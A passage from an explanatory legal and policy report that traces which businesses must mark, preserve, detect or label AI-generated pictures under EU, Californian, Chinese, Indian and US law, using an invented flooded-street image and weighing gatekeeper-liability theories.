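CEPIC is less clear about which agencies have duties. It says most of its members will be deployers, which it describes as businesses that generate AI output. But ten of the twelve German agencies that disclosed their holdings to Bauernschmitt offered no AI pictures. An agency that only resells other people's pictures is neither a provider nor a deployer, and CEPIC's guidance doesn't cover this case. Its shortened quotation from Article 50(4) also makes artistic works look exempt, although CEPIC correctly explains below it that they need some disclosure.

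### The flooded street, link by link

The table applies these rules to the original example, assuming that the designer made the picture after 2 August 2026 and that nobody further along the chain changed it with AI.

| Link | What it does | Position under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Runs the generator | Must mark the picture and offer a detector |
| Designer | Generates the picture to sell it | Must label it if it is a deep fake |
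| Stock library | Stores and licenses it | No duty; encouraged to preserve marks and labels |
| Second agency | Resells it | No duty; encouraged to preserve marks and labels |
| Newspaper | Licenses and publishes it | Apparently no duty; encouraged to inform readers |
| Social platform | Displays the newspaper's post | No duty; encouraged to preserve marks and labels |
| Private user | Reposts a screenshot | No duty |

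The designer is the only party in the chain with a duty to tell people that AI made the picture. The Commission regards anyone who regularly earns money from an activity as acting professionally, so a designer who regularly sells AI pictures is a deployer. Someone who uploads a single picture as a hobby might not be.

The designer's duty is less clear. Ticking Adobe's AI box tells the library and its customers that the picture was made by AI, but the label has to reach people when they first see the picture. The catalogue flag may be enough if the designer's audience is only the buyers who search the catalogue, but not if it includes the readers of any newspaper that licenses the picture, because those readers never see Adobe's page.

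Deployers don't have to consider people they couldn't reasonably expect to see the content. The Commission's examples of limited audiences are subscribers to part of a website and readers of a company newsletter. A stock library is different because it exists to get pictures published elsewhere, so the wider reading seems more convincing.

But the designer can do little to reach those readers. Adobe writes the licence, and the designer never learns which newspaper bought the picture. Printing "AI" in the corner would keep the label with the picture, but a buyer with hundreds of millions of other pictures to choose from will probably take one without a label. The library could solve this much more easily by requiring customers to label the picture, but the Act doesn't oblige it to.

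The fine is also unlikely to deter the designer. In the earlier invented example, a contributor earned $1,000 a year by hiding the use of AI and $700 by declaring it. If the contributor counts as a small business and has no other income, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $30, against a gain of $300 a year from hiding it. The threat of losing the Adobe account is a much stronger deterrent.

The user who reposts the screenshot with the words "my street this morning" is the only person in the chain who lies about the picture, but they have no duty under Article 50 because they didn't use the AI system. Even if they had generated the picture themselves, they would be exempt because the Commission exempts people who make deep fakes for social media in a personal capacity.

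Some businesses change roles when they use AI themselves. Shutterstock is a provider if it offers a generator under its own name, and an agency that uses AI to produce pictures for sale is a deployer. Neither is merely a distributor of the resulting pictures. But the same company may have no duty for a picture in its catalogue that a contributor made.

### A newspaper that licenses an AI picture

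A newspaper that licenses a finished AI picture seems to have no duty under Article 50. This is an inference from the definition of a deployer as someone who uses an AI system, since the newspaper uses only a picture. The Commission's examples of deployers don't include such a newspaper, and the Commission excludes businesses that receive AI content without having authority over the system that made it.

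A lawyer could argue the opposite from paragraph 12, where the Commission describes a deployer's authority as covering how the system is used "including its outputs". The newspaper selects the picture, crops it and writes the caption, so it decides how to use the output. It also does more than a hosting service, which only stores and transmits what others upload. And Article 50(5) requires that people receive the information by the time they first see the content, which will rarely happen if only the designer has to provide it.

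These arguments seem weaker than the definition. Under paragraph 12, a deployer also takes responsibility for the decision to deploy the AI system, and the newspaper made no such decision. The exclusion in paragraph 16 covers anyone without authority over the system, even if they do more than transmit content. The designer still has a duty to inform readers, however hard it is to carry out. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

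A newspaper that generates a picture of a flooded street in ChatGPT must label it if readers could take it for a photograph. If the inference is right, the newspaper has no such duty when it licenses a nearly identical AI picture from Adobe for about $3. A publisher that dislikes labels would therefore have a reason to buy AI pictures instead of making them. It probably couldn't avoid the duty by ordering a subsidiary to generate them, because the Commission counts decisions made within a corporate group.

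The newspaper would lose this advantage if it used AI to change the picture substantially, for example by adding the local church to the flooded street. It would then become a deployer and have to label the result. The newspaper can voluntarily label the unaltered picture without taking on a legal duty, because the Commission says in paragraph 17 that a business doesn't become a deployer just by labelling content.

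### What other European law may still require

The Digital Services Act applies to platforms whether or not they use AI. The largest platforms and search engines have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the effect of disinformation on elections. Article 35(1)(k) lists prominent labels on deceptive images, audio and video among the measures they can take. The article covers fakes made with any technology, including a photo with a flood painted in by hand.

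But labels are only one possible measure, and the duty concerns risks across the whole service. Missing the label on one picture of a flooded street wouldn't by itself put Instagram in breach of the DSA, but a regulator would have a much stronger case if Instagram missed the labels on thousands of fake disaster pictures during an election campaign. The Commission notes that machine-readable marks can help platforms find such pictures, which gives the largest platforms a legal reason to read the marks even though the AI Act doesn't require it.

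Consumer law is more useful against advertisers. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product or service. An insurer that only commissions an advert may not be a deployer, but it can still break this rule if the picture in the advert misleads people about what the policy covers. A label doesn't excuse a misleading advert, since the Commission says unlawful content remains unlawful even when labelled.

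The directive gives little help to a newspaper that unknowingly licenses an AI picture, because it protects consumers and the newspaper is a business. The newspaper would have to rely on its contract with the library or agency. The press's own professional rules, which the Commission mentions as a possible separate source of labelling duties, may give the newspaper's readers some protection.

The people in a picture also have rights. If the designer had based the woman in the doorway on a photograph of a neighbour, data protection law and the neighbour's rights over her image could apply. These rights don't depend on whether the picture has a label, and some may bind a newspaper that never used the AI system.

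## Laws outside the EU that bind distributors or punish the removal of marks

The EU's AI Act lets Instagram strip the metadata from the picture of the flooded street. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly doing this. China has required platforms to look for marks and add labels since September 2025, and India has had similar rules since February 2026. US copyright law has protected some kinds of metadata since 1998, but it is hard to use against a company whose software removes that metadata by default.

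### What California requires of AI companies

California's AI Transparency Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. SB 1000, which became law and took effect on 30 September, rewrote much of it. The original Act covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed this threshold, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generator that the public in California can use, including the makers of small apps. In the 2025 test of 50 generators, small apps marked their images much less often than large companies did.

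Under the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), AI companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems create or alter. The mark must record the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. As far as technically feasible, it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A company that writes only metadata will struggle to meet this standard. Companies must also offer a free tool that checks content for their marks.

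The rewrite requires marks to comply or work with widely recognised industry standards. The Act originally let generators use marks that followed no industry standard, but required platforms to read only marks that followed one. An AI company could have used its own secret watermark, and every platform could lawfully have ignored it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, gave this as a reason for the rewrite.

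SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer users a visible label. Becker argued that such labels suggest that unlabeled content is authentic, an example of the implied-truth effect. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had sponsored the earlier bill on platforms, objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Both have a point, but a label printed in the picture would also have remained after a business discarded the metadata.

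Companies don't have to mark "minor modifications", which include cropping, resizing and colour changes. Readers are misled in the same way whether an AI tool crops two rescue workers out of a photograph of a real flood or erases them, but the file needs a mark only if the tool erases them.

When an AI company licenses its system to an app, it must tell the app's maker about the Act. If the company learns that the maker has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. After a warning, the maker has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the maker does neither, the AI company must report it to the state's attorney general. The earlier text, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*, was stricter and required the company to revoke the licence. The AI company doesn't have to monitor its licensees, so an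 app that loses the watermark may go unnoticed for a long time.

There is little evidence yet of how well companies comply. In the September test, researchers found no machine-readable mark in Luma's files. The Act then applied to Luma only if it had more than a million monthly users. That threshold no longer applies, so Luma must now add a hidden mark if people in California can use its generator, unless its files already carry a watermark that the researchers couldn't detect.

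A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice should need little extra work to comply with California's Act. The chairs of the group that drafted the Code's marking rules said the Act helped shape those rules, according to the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

### What large platforms must do from January 2027

In October 2025 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) extended the Act to companies that distribute content. The legislature then revised their duties before they had begun to apply. Under the current text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a large platform must do four things:

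- Look for provenance data in the content it distributes, or attached to or "otherwise associated with" that content.
- Show users whether the data identify the content as AI-generated, substantially altered by AI or captured by a camera, and name the system or device.
- Let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link or as a separate download.
- Not knowingly strip the data or a digital signature from content that people upload, view or download, as far as is technically feasible.

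If the newspaper posts the picture of the flooded street with its manifest intact, Instagram will have to find the manifest, tell users that AI made the picture and keep the record in the copies it distributes. The information must be "clearly and conspicuously available", so a label that users see only after opening the post's description may not be enough. The words "otherwise associated with" could also cover a manifest stored online, if a watermark in the picture leads to it.

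The Act lets platforms ignore marks that neither follow nor work with a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, but it doesn't name any specification. Content Credentials almost certainly qualify, and IPTC's Digital Source Type probably does too. It is less clear whether the "AIGC" entry that some generators write qualifies, because it comes from a standard that is compulsory in China but not in California.

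California doesn't require platforms to run an AI detector or ask uploaders whether they used AI. If a user posts a screenshot of the flooded street and no mark has survived, the platform has no duty to label the picture.

The ban on stripping applies only to platforms that do it "knowingly", but the Act doesn't require an intention to deceive anyone. A regulator would have a good argument that a platform acts knowingly if it keeps running software that its engineers know discards metadata, especially as several published tests have shown that it does. The platform could respond that the software works automatically and that nobody decided to remove the mark from a particular picture.

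The platform's other defence is that keeping the record was not technically feasible. Resizing breaks the original manifest, but the platform can add a new one, as TikTok already does for downloads. Location data and names are more difficult, because the Act doesn't require platforms to keep personal information, but removing it can invalidate the manifest. A platform could cite this as a reason to delete everything, although it could also sign a new manifest with only the AI entry.

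The Consumer Technology Association opposed the platform rules in 2025 because it thought the legislature was acting before the tools for compliance were widely available (Senate Judiciary Committee, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). That argument is now weaker for metadata, which platforms have shown they can read and write, but redaction tools are still immature.

The original text also worried copyright owners, who feared it would encourage piracy because it let a platform comply by offering users a download of the content with its data attached. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of AB 2713, explains that users would instead download only the data, in a format that they can't easily attach to unrelated content. Without that condition, someone could try to attach the record of a real photograph to a fake.

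From January 2027, AB 853 also bars websites that offer AI models for download from knowingly offering a generator that doesn't add the required marks. This could help with apps built on open models, which often lost the developer's watermark in the 2025 test. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must add a hidden record by default, as far as is technically feasible. Platforms could then identify many more real photographs as real.

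### Whether a stock library counts as a large platform

The Act defines a *large online platform* as a service open to the public that is a social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform or a stand-alone search engine. The service must distribute content to people who didn't help create it and have had more than two million unique monthly users during the previous 12 months.

Adobe Stock is open to the public and distributes pictures to customers who didn't make them. Even if it has enough users, it isn't obviously one of the four kinds of service. It isn't a social network or a messaging service, and it is hardly a stand-alone search engine, because its search covers only its own catalogue. That leaves "file-sharing platform", which the Act doesn't define. California could argue that Adobe Stock fits because contributors upload files and customers download them. Adobe could reply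 that it sells licences, whereas a file-sharing service lets people pass files to one another.

The drafts of AB 853 support Adobe. The version described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in April 2025 covered "content-sharing" platforms and advertising networks, and the May version added web browsers. The final text says "file-sharing" instead of "content-sharing" and leaves out advertising networks and browsers. A stock library fits the earlier wording much better, so a court could conclude that lawmakers chose the narrower term deliberately. The drafts don't explain the change, but a stock library is probably not covered.

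Adobe must therefore mark the flooded street when Firefly generates it, but the Act probably lets Adobe Stock remove the mark before delivering the picture to a customer. The second agency, the newspaper's website and an independent advertising network don't fit the definition either, but Google's search engine probably does. Google would then have to show the mark to people who find the picture through a search, if the newspaper's website had kept it.

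### Penalties and removal by users

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A platform that broke the rules throughout 2027 would owe about $1.8 million (365 × $5,000) if its whole failure counted as one violation a day. The Act doesn't specify whether each stripped picture is a separate violation. If it is, stripping a thousand pictures in one day would cost $5 million. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue, so a photographer or a misled reader can't.

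The Act doesn't punish a private user who removes a mark, so someone can remove the mark from the flooded street and post the result on Instagram without breaking it. Instagram then has no mark to preserve. The May 2025 draft would have banned software and online services designed mainly to remove hidden marks, but the versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) show that the legislature deleted this ban before passing it.

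### China: platforms must check, label and mark again

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, cover more of the stages a picture passes through. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in AGORA's English translation, requires AI companies to write a hidden mark into the metadata of every generated file, but only encourages invisible watermarks. Companies must also add a visible label to some kinds of content, broadly those that could confuse the public. A customer may ask for a version without the visible label, but must first accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months.

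Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata of what users upload. What they tell viewers depends on what they find.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or traces of AI | The platform suspects that the content is AI-generated |

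A user who honestly declares that a picture is AI-made therefore gets only a "may be" label if the file has lost its metadata, even if the user knows that AI made it. The wording protects viewers against mistaken declarations, but it also makes reliable ones sound doubtful.

In all three cases, the platform must add its name or code and a reference number to the file's metadata. If a user uploads a screenshot of the flooded street image and declares it AI-generated, the platform must mark the new file. If the user then downloads that file and uploads it elsewhere, the next platform can read the mark. California's Act only requires platforms to keep existing marks.

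Users who publish AI content must declare it and use the platform's label. The measures don't limit this duty to the person who generated the content, so it also seems to cover the user who reposts the picture of the flooded street as "my street this morning". That user has no such duty under the EU's AI Act. But someone who found the picture unlabelled may not know that AI made it.

Article 10 forbids organisations and individuals to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the required labels, visible or hidden. It also forbids them to supply tools or services for doing so. A newspaper whose publishing system drops metadata from every picture probably wouldn't break this rule, because the loss is routine rather than malicious. The measures set no fines of their own and refer to penalties in other Chinese laws.

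It is less clear how far the platform rules apply to the picture trade. A Chinese stock website that publishes contributors' uploads could count as a platform for distributing content online, but an agency that sends a file directly to a newspaper fits that description poorly. The ban on malicious removal would apply to both.

The notice introducing the China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is addressed to police and broadcasting authorities as well as internet regulators. According to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, which reviews the first ten months, the internet regulator mainly pursues AI services and platforms, while the police concentrate on people who spread fake news.

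### How well China's rules work

OCPL found that AI companies label their output, but some sell the unlabelled versions that the exemption allows. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts a visible watermark on free users' output but not on paying users' output. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Files from the Chinese service must keep the hidden metadata even when the customer pays to remove the visible label.

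Platforms miss a lot of AI content. In February 2026, a researcher from the publication ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on the social platform Rednote. OCPL found more on Rednote and WeChat in early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun. Neither measured the share of AI videos without labels, so their observations can't be compared with the upload tests of Western platforms.

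The volume of uploads explains part of the problem. People upload more than 130 million videos a day to the Chinese internet. Most may be ordinary recordings, but platforms have to check them to find out. One official campaign removed 960,000 items in two months, equal to less than 1% of one day's video uploads, and some of those items had nothing to do with AI labels.

When the metadata is gone and the user doesn't disclose that AI was used, platforms depend on detectors and human reviewers. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors identified 91% of fully AI-generated images, but only 55% of real pictures that AI had partly changed. Detectors also mistake human work for AI work. Digital artists on Chinese platforms have had so much trouble with "may contain AI" labels that some livestream themselves drawing to prove the work is theirs.

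This problem comes from requiring platforms to label suspected content, and California's platforms avoid it by reading only marks. China sets precise technical rules for the labels, such as their size, but OCPL points out that it has no binding standard for how accurately platforms must detect AI. A platform that fears punishment for missing fakes can therefore make its detector stricter, even if it then mislabels more work by honest artists.

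People also still remove marks deliberately, despite China's ban. OCPL found free software that removes visible watermarks, and paid removal services on the shopping site Taobao. The compulsory metadata is even easier to remove. China could make its hidden marks more durable by requiring invisible watermarks as well as metadata, as the EU's Code normally does.

### India: declarations that platforms must verify

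India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026 apply to "synthetically generated information", which means artificial or altered images, video and audio showing people or events that viewers could take for real. Routine editing that doesn't change the meaning is exempt.

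Services that let people create such content must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mark, with a unique identifier. They may not let users remove or suppress the label or the metadata. This prevents an AI company from offering paying customers an unlabelled version, as Dreamina does in China.

Before publishing an upload, social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use suitable technical measures to verify the answer, and display a label if the declaration or the check shows that it is. The flooded street would need a label on Instagram in India if the newspaper declared it synthetic or Instagram found the mark. A stock library isn't a social network, so the rule wouldn't require it to ask its contributors.

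A platform that fails in these duties can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. Losing it could cost the platform much more than California's $5,000 if a post is defamatory or fraudulent, but hardly anything if the post is a harmless AI landscape. India's rules also have the same detection problem as China's, because an automated check can wrongly accept or reject a user's answer. The upload tests of social platforms described earlier were not designed to measure compliance with India's rules.

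### US copyright law and the photographs that lost their metadata

Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act forbids removing *copyright management information* without permission, or distributing copies knowing that someone else has removed it. The section applies to everyone, including libraries, agencies and newspapers, and an owner can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

But the owner has to prove that the removal was intentional and that the defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. A company that deletes metadata to make its website faster may meet the first condition but not the second.

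In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), the federal appeals court for the western US applied this test to ordinary image processing. Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents, who uploaded the pictures to property databases that ran on CoreLogic's software. The software made smaller copies of the pictures without carrying over the metadata, which could include the photographer's name and copyright notice. The newspaper's publishing system loses the marks on the flooded street picture in the same way.

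The photographers argued that people could copy their pictures more easily once the metadata was gone. The court replied that this was only a general possibility, which exists whenever anyone removes metadata. Owners must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that infringement was a likely result, though they don't have to identify a particular future infringement. Evidence of a past pattern of infringement linked to missing metadata could be enough. The photographers had no such evidence, and neither had checked the metadata of pictures in the databases before the lawsuit. CoreLogic won, but by then it had changed its software to keep the metadata.

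The ruling makes routine stripping very hard to punish. Suppose a photographer sues a newspaper because its website removes her name from every picture. She would need evidence that the newspaper had reason to expect the removal to lead to infringement, such as earlier cases in which a missing name helped people copy its photographs. A letter that only asks the newspaper to preserve metadata might not be enough. California's ban avoids this problem because a regulator has to prove only that a platform stripped the data knowingly.

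### Whether an AI mark is copyright information

A company that strips AI marks on purpose may not break Section 1202, because the marks may not count as copyright management information. That term includes the work's title and other information that identifies it, the names of the author and copyright owner, the terms of use, and numbers or links that refer to such information. The words "Created using Generative AI" describe how someone made a picture but don't identify the picture, its author or its owner.

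Other parts of the same record could qualify for protection. A manifest may name the photographer, and a unique identifier arguably identifies the work. If an editor uses AI to extend the sky in her photograph, the manifest could contain both her name and the record of the AI edit. Deleting the whole manifest would then remove some protected information, and a lawsuit over the removal of her name might indirectly protect the AI entry. A separate field that contains only the Digital Source Type would lack this indirect protection.

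Section 1202 is least useful for fully AI-generated pictures, where the AI mark matters most to viewers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that US copyright requires a human author. If the designer contributed too little to count as the author of the flooded street picture, nobody owns a copyright in it. Copying it then doesn't infringe copyright, so removing its mark can't help anyone infringe.

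Senators Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich introduced the COPIED Act in Congress in 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill would forbid anyone to knowingly remove or tamper with provenance information as part of an unfair or deceptive business practice. Large platforms would face a broader ban, with an exception for security research. The bill's definition of a platform includes services that aggregate content and earn at least $50 million a year, so it could reach a large stock library more easily than California's Act does.

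The 2025 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Who must do what

The table compares the duties that apply at different points on a picture's path. "Declare" means telling a platform that AI made the content, and "display" means showing viewers a label or other notice. California's duties for platforms apply from January 2027.

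| Jurisdiction | Mark | Declare | Preserve | Detect | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | AI companies | Nobody | Nobody; the Commission encourages distributors to do so | Nobody; AI companies must offer a means of detection | Professional users of AI, for deep fakes and some text |
| California | AI companies | Nobody | Large platforms | Large platforms, but only standard marks | Large platforms, if they find such a mark |
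| New York | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Advertisers who know that a performer is synthetic |
| China | AI companies; platforms add their own entry | Users who publish AI content | No general duty, but nobody may remove labels maliciously | Platforms, using metadata and traces of AI | AI companies for some content; platforms; users who publish it |
| India | Services that create synthetic content | Users of large social platforms | Services that create it may not let users remove marks | Large social platforms, to verify declarations | Services that create it and large social platforms |
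| US copyright law | Nobody | Nobody | Everyone, but only copyright information and only if removal is likely to aid infringement | Nobody | Nobody |

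## Which link should carry the duty: the options compared

Lawmakers have given similar jobs to different businesses. China makes platforms look for AI content, the EU only encourages them to keep the marks on it, and New York puts its duty on advertisers. To compare these choices, it helps to divide "disclosure" into the separate jobs someone has to do before a viewer learns that AI made the picture of the flooded street.

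### Five duties

- *Mark at creation.* The generator writes a sign of AI origin into the file.
- *Declare at sale.* The designer tells the library that AI made the picture, and each later seller tells its customer.
- *Preserve in transit.* Each business that handles the file keeps the mark, or writes an equivalent one when it resizes the picture.
- *Detect when the mark is missing.* Someone examines the picture for traces of AI, or asks the supplier where it came from.
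- *Display to the viewer.* The newspaper or platform shows a label.

Marking, declaring, preserving, detecting and displaying a picture's AI origin require different abilities. The generator can mark the picture as AI-made because it has just produced it. A declaration depends on the seller's honesty. Preservation requires neither knowledge of the picture's origin nor honesty, since a web server can copy a text field without anyone reading it. Detection requires judgement and is sometimes wrong. Display requires contact with the viewer, which the AI company lost when the designer downloaded the file.

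The jobs also depend on one another. If the newspaper drops the mark, the platform must rely on detection, which costs far more. If every business preserves the mark but nobody displays it, only people who inspect files will know that AI made the picture.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, start from a world in which everyone is perfectly informed and bargaining costs nothing. In that world, it wouldn't matter for efficiency which business had the duty to keep a mark. If the mark was worth more to readers than it cost the newspaper to keep, readers would pay the newspaper to keep it.

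Readers can't negotiate with a newspaper's web developers, so it matters who the law makes responsible. For accidents and pollution, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose a missing mark on the picture of the flooded street does €10 of harm, keeping the mark costs the newspaper one cent, and a forensic examination costs €8. Both measures cost less than the harm, but the examination wastes €7.99 if the newspaper could have kept the mark. A business that deletes metadata to save a cent can therefore cost the next business €8.

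Lawmakers often don't know who the cheapest avoider is. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed would give the duty to the party that can most easily correct a wrong choice by bargaining with the others. A stock library is a good candidate, because it has contracts with both its contributors and its customers. If the law wrongly gave Adobe a job that the designer could do more cheaply, Adobe could change its upload terms to pass the job to the designer. A reader given the job by mistake could stop reading but couldn't pass the job to anyone else.

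They consider how a rule distributes wealth as well as how efficient it is, so a lawmaker may accept a more expensive solution if the cheapest one would burden a two-person picture agency.

### Who can block the misconduct

The user who reposts the flooded street as "my street this morning" could easily avoid the harm by not lying. But the police won't look for this user, who probably couldn't pay much in damages. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should instead penalise people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor mainly profit from it, such as the accountants of a fraudulent company.

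Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for holding gatekeepers liable. The misconduct must be serious and workable penalties must not deter it. The gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to act. They must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if wrongdoers would rather go elsewhere. The law must be able to make them detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also counts the harm to innocent people, which here could include an honest photographer whose work a library refuses out of caution.

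The seriousness condition limits this argument. A fake disaster photograph can meet that condition, but an AI-generated living room behind an accurate picture of a sofa hardly can, whether or not it is labelled. Kraakman's reasoning therefore supports duties aimed at deception better than a duty to label every AI picture.

Huang's dissertation on gatekeepers summarises Kraakman as requiring that gatekeepers already have an incentive to act, which seems to contradict the condition Zittrain quotes. Both conditions make sense for a stock library with mixed incentives like Adobe's. A regulator wouldn't have to force such a library to do everything, but the library won't do enough unprompted.

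*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) explains that a gatekeeper's main tool is to refuse service, which fails if wrongdoers can easily find a less careful gatekeeper. A contributor whom Adobe bans can try another library or post the picture directly on Instagram. Someone whom Instagram bans has a harder time replacing it, because the audience is there.

*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that such duties in company law are justified only if, together with direct liability, they deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that this is hard to show. The same burden of proof applies here, and nobody has published a comparison of what it costs a library, a newspaper and a platform to prevent one misleading picture.

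### How much the weakest link matters

The comparison should cover benefits as well as costs, because the same improvement can save many more marks at one link than at another. Suppose 1,000 marked AI pictures pass through four businesses, with invented survival rates of 95% at the library, 90% at the second agency, 50% at the newspaper and 30% at the platform. If the losses are independent, about 128 marks, or 13%, survive all four (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3).

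If the platform raises its rate from 0.3 to 0.9, the share of marks that arrive triples to 38%, or 385 marks instead of 128. If the library keeps every mark instead, the share reaches only 13.5%, a gain of about seven marks. The 5% of files on which the library still fails may also be the most expensive to fix, since they are probably unusual.

But with a duty on the platform alone, only 43% of marks would arrive even if the platform never lost one, because the newspaper would still lose half of those it received. If the newspaper and the platform each kept 90% of the marks they received, 69% would arrive.

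A mark "arrives" here if it is in the copy the viewer receives, so a platform that shows a label but deletes the mark counts as losing it.

The results above assume that every picture was marked when it was created. If only half were, every result would halve, and the share couldn't exceed 50% even if all four businesses kept every mark. Marking at creation works like a fifth link, and the table shows when it becomes the weakest one.

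| AI pictures marked at creation | Marks that arrive with no change | Platform raised to 0.9 | Marking raised to 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 31% | 12% | 35% |
| 50% | 6% | 19% | 12% | 35% |
| 20% | 3% | 8% | 12% | 35% |

At these survival rates, better marking helps more than a better platform only if fewer than 30% of AI pictures are marked when they are generated. The 2025 test of generators found marks from 38% of systems, and later tests of popular tools found a much higher share, so for ordinary pictures, marks lost in handling are probably a bigger problem than marks never added.

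Preserving marks better may not help viewers identify deceptive pictures. Suppose nearly all honest users keep the generator's mark, while everyone who wants to deceive uploads a screenshot or uses a tool that writes no mark. Better preservation would then triple the number of honest pictures that reach viewers with a mark, but the deceptive ones would still have none. Only detection or a declaration could identify those, and a liar won't declare truthfully.

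### The generator alone

No prominent organisation seems to argue that AI companies should carry every duty for ever. TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025) comes closest. The technology trade group led a coalition that asked California's legislators to reject AB 853, the bill that gave duties to platforms. TechNet called further requirements premature because the state's earlier law on AI generators had not yet taken effect. It also complained that the bill didn't settle who is liable when someone modifies content further down the chain.

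The best argument for placing the duty on the AI company is that it is the only business that doesn't have to guess whether a picture was made by AI. After one change, its software can mark millions of pictures at almost no cost per picture. A regulator can check compliance by generating a few pictures and looking for the marks. Holding one company to a clear rule is also easier than working out whether the designer, the retoucher or the newspaper destroyed the mark when all three altered the picture.

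TechNet's argument about liability still has force, although its argument about timing no longer applies because the generator law began to apply in August 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) raises the same liability problem in Europe, where it is unclear how liability would be divided between the AI company and others in the chain if someone removed a robust mark from a deepfake and spread the picture widely.

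The "generator" can be two businesses, the developer of the model and the maker of the app. According to Slaughter and May, the first draft of the EU's Code would have placed firm obligations on model developers that signed it. The final version only encourages them to add marks. This fits the Act, which regulates systems, but it leaves the work to thousands of app makers when a few model developers could do much of it.

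Enforcement also takes more than checking for a mark. A regulator can easily see that a mark is missing, but without common benchmarks can't easily prove that one is too fragile. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) also notes this lack of benchmarks.

The larger weakness is that the AI company loses control of a picture after the first download. In the invented example, 87% of the marks would disappear even if the company marked every picture perfectly. The company also has little commercial reason to prevent this, because some customers prefer unmarked pictures.

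### The seller, with the marketplace checking

The documentary maker who found AI videos on Adobe Stock wanted suppliers to prove that their work was not AI-generated. The German magazines that ask agencies to sign liability letters also want the supplier to be responsible for a fake. The magazines paid for a photograph and relied on a professional seller to deliver one.

Sellers are normally responsible for describing their goods accurately, and can't blame the buyer for not testing them. The designer knows that AI made the image of the flooded street and can say so in seconds. Unlike an anonymous user, the designer also has an account, a payment address and future earnings, so the library can close the account or withhold money without going to court.

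Zittrain summarises several gatekeeper roles that Kraakman distinguished. *Bouncers* turn away people who fail a simple test, while *chaperones* have a long relationship with a client and watch their behaviour more closely. A stock library with tens of thousands of contributors can be a bouncer, and a picture agency that works with the same 50 photographers for years can be a chaperone. The agency would notice if one of them delivered aerial views of a country they had never visited.

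Closing an account deters only people who have something to lose, which is also the problem with Adobe's newcomers. With better checking, smaller penalties can deter people. To deter a contributor who gains $300 a year by hiding the use of AI, the possible loss must exceed $3,000 if the chance of discovery is 10%, but only $600 if it is 50%.

This position also covers only pictures that someone sells. The repost of the flooded street never passes through a marketplace, and neither do most pictures on social media.

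### Everyone, by a rule against removal

The COPIED Act, introduced by Senators Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich, comes closest to this position. The Senate Commerce Committee describes it as a ban on removal by anyone, but the bill's text is narrower for ordinary businesses.

A general ban has three advantages. A picture desk can leave the metadata on the image of the flooded street alone without knowing who made it or whether readers might mistake it for a photograph. Wrongdoers can't avoid the rule by sending a file through a business the law doesn't cover, whereas California's law leaves such a gap between the AI company and the large platforms. The ban also protects everything the mark contains, including information that a person shown in a fake might need. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, quoted in *Organizations in Support of Cantwell-led COPIED Act* from Senator Cantwell's office, supports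 the bill because tracing content to its origin would help victims identify those responsible. The union wants a "fully transparent and accountable supply chain".

A regulator could enforce such a rule by uploading a marked file, downloading it and comparing the two, as researchers have done on social platforms. This would identify the business that lost the mark, which an unmarked file found on the internet can't do by itself. But there are many more websites than generators, so the regulator would never test most websites.

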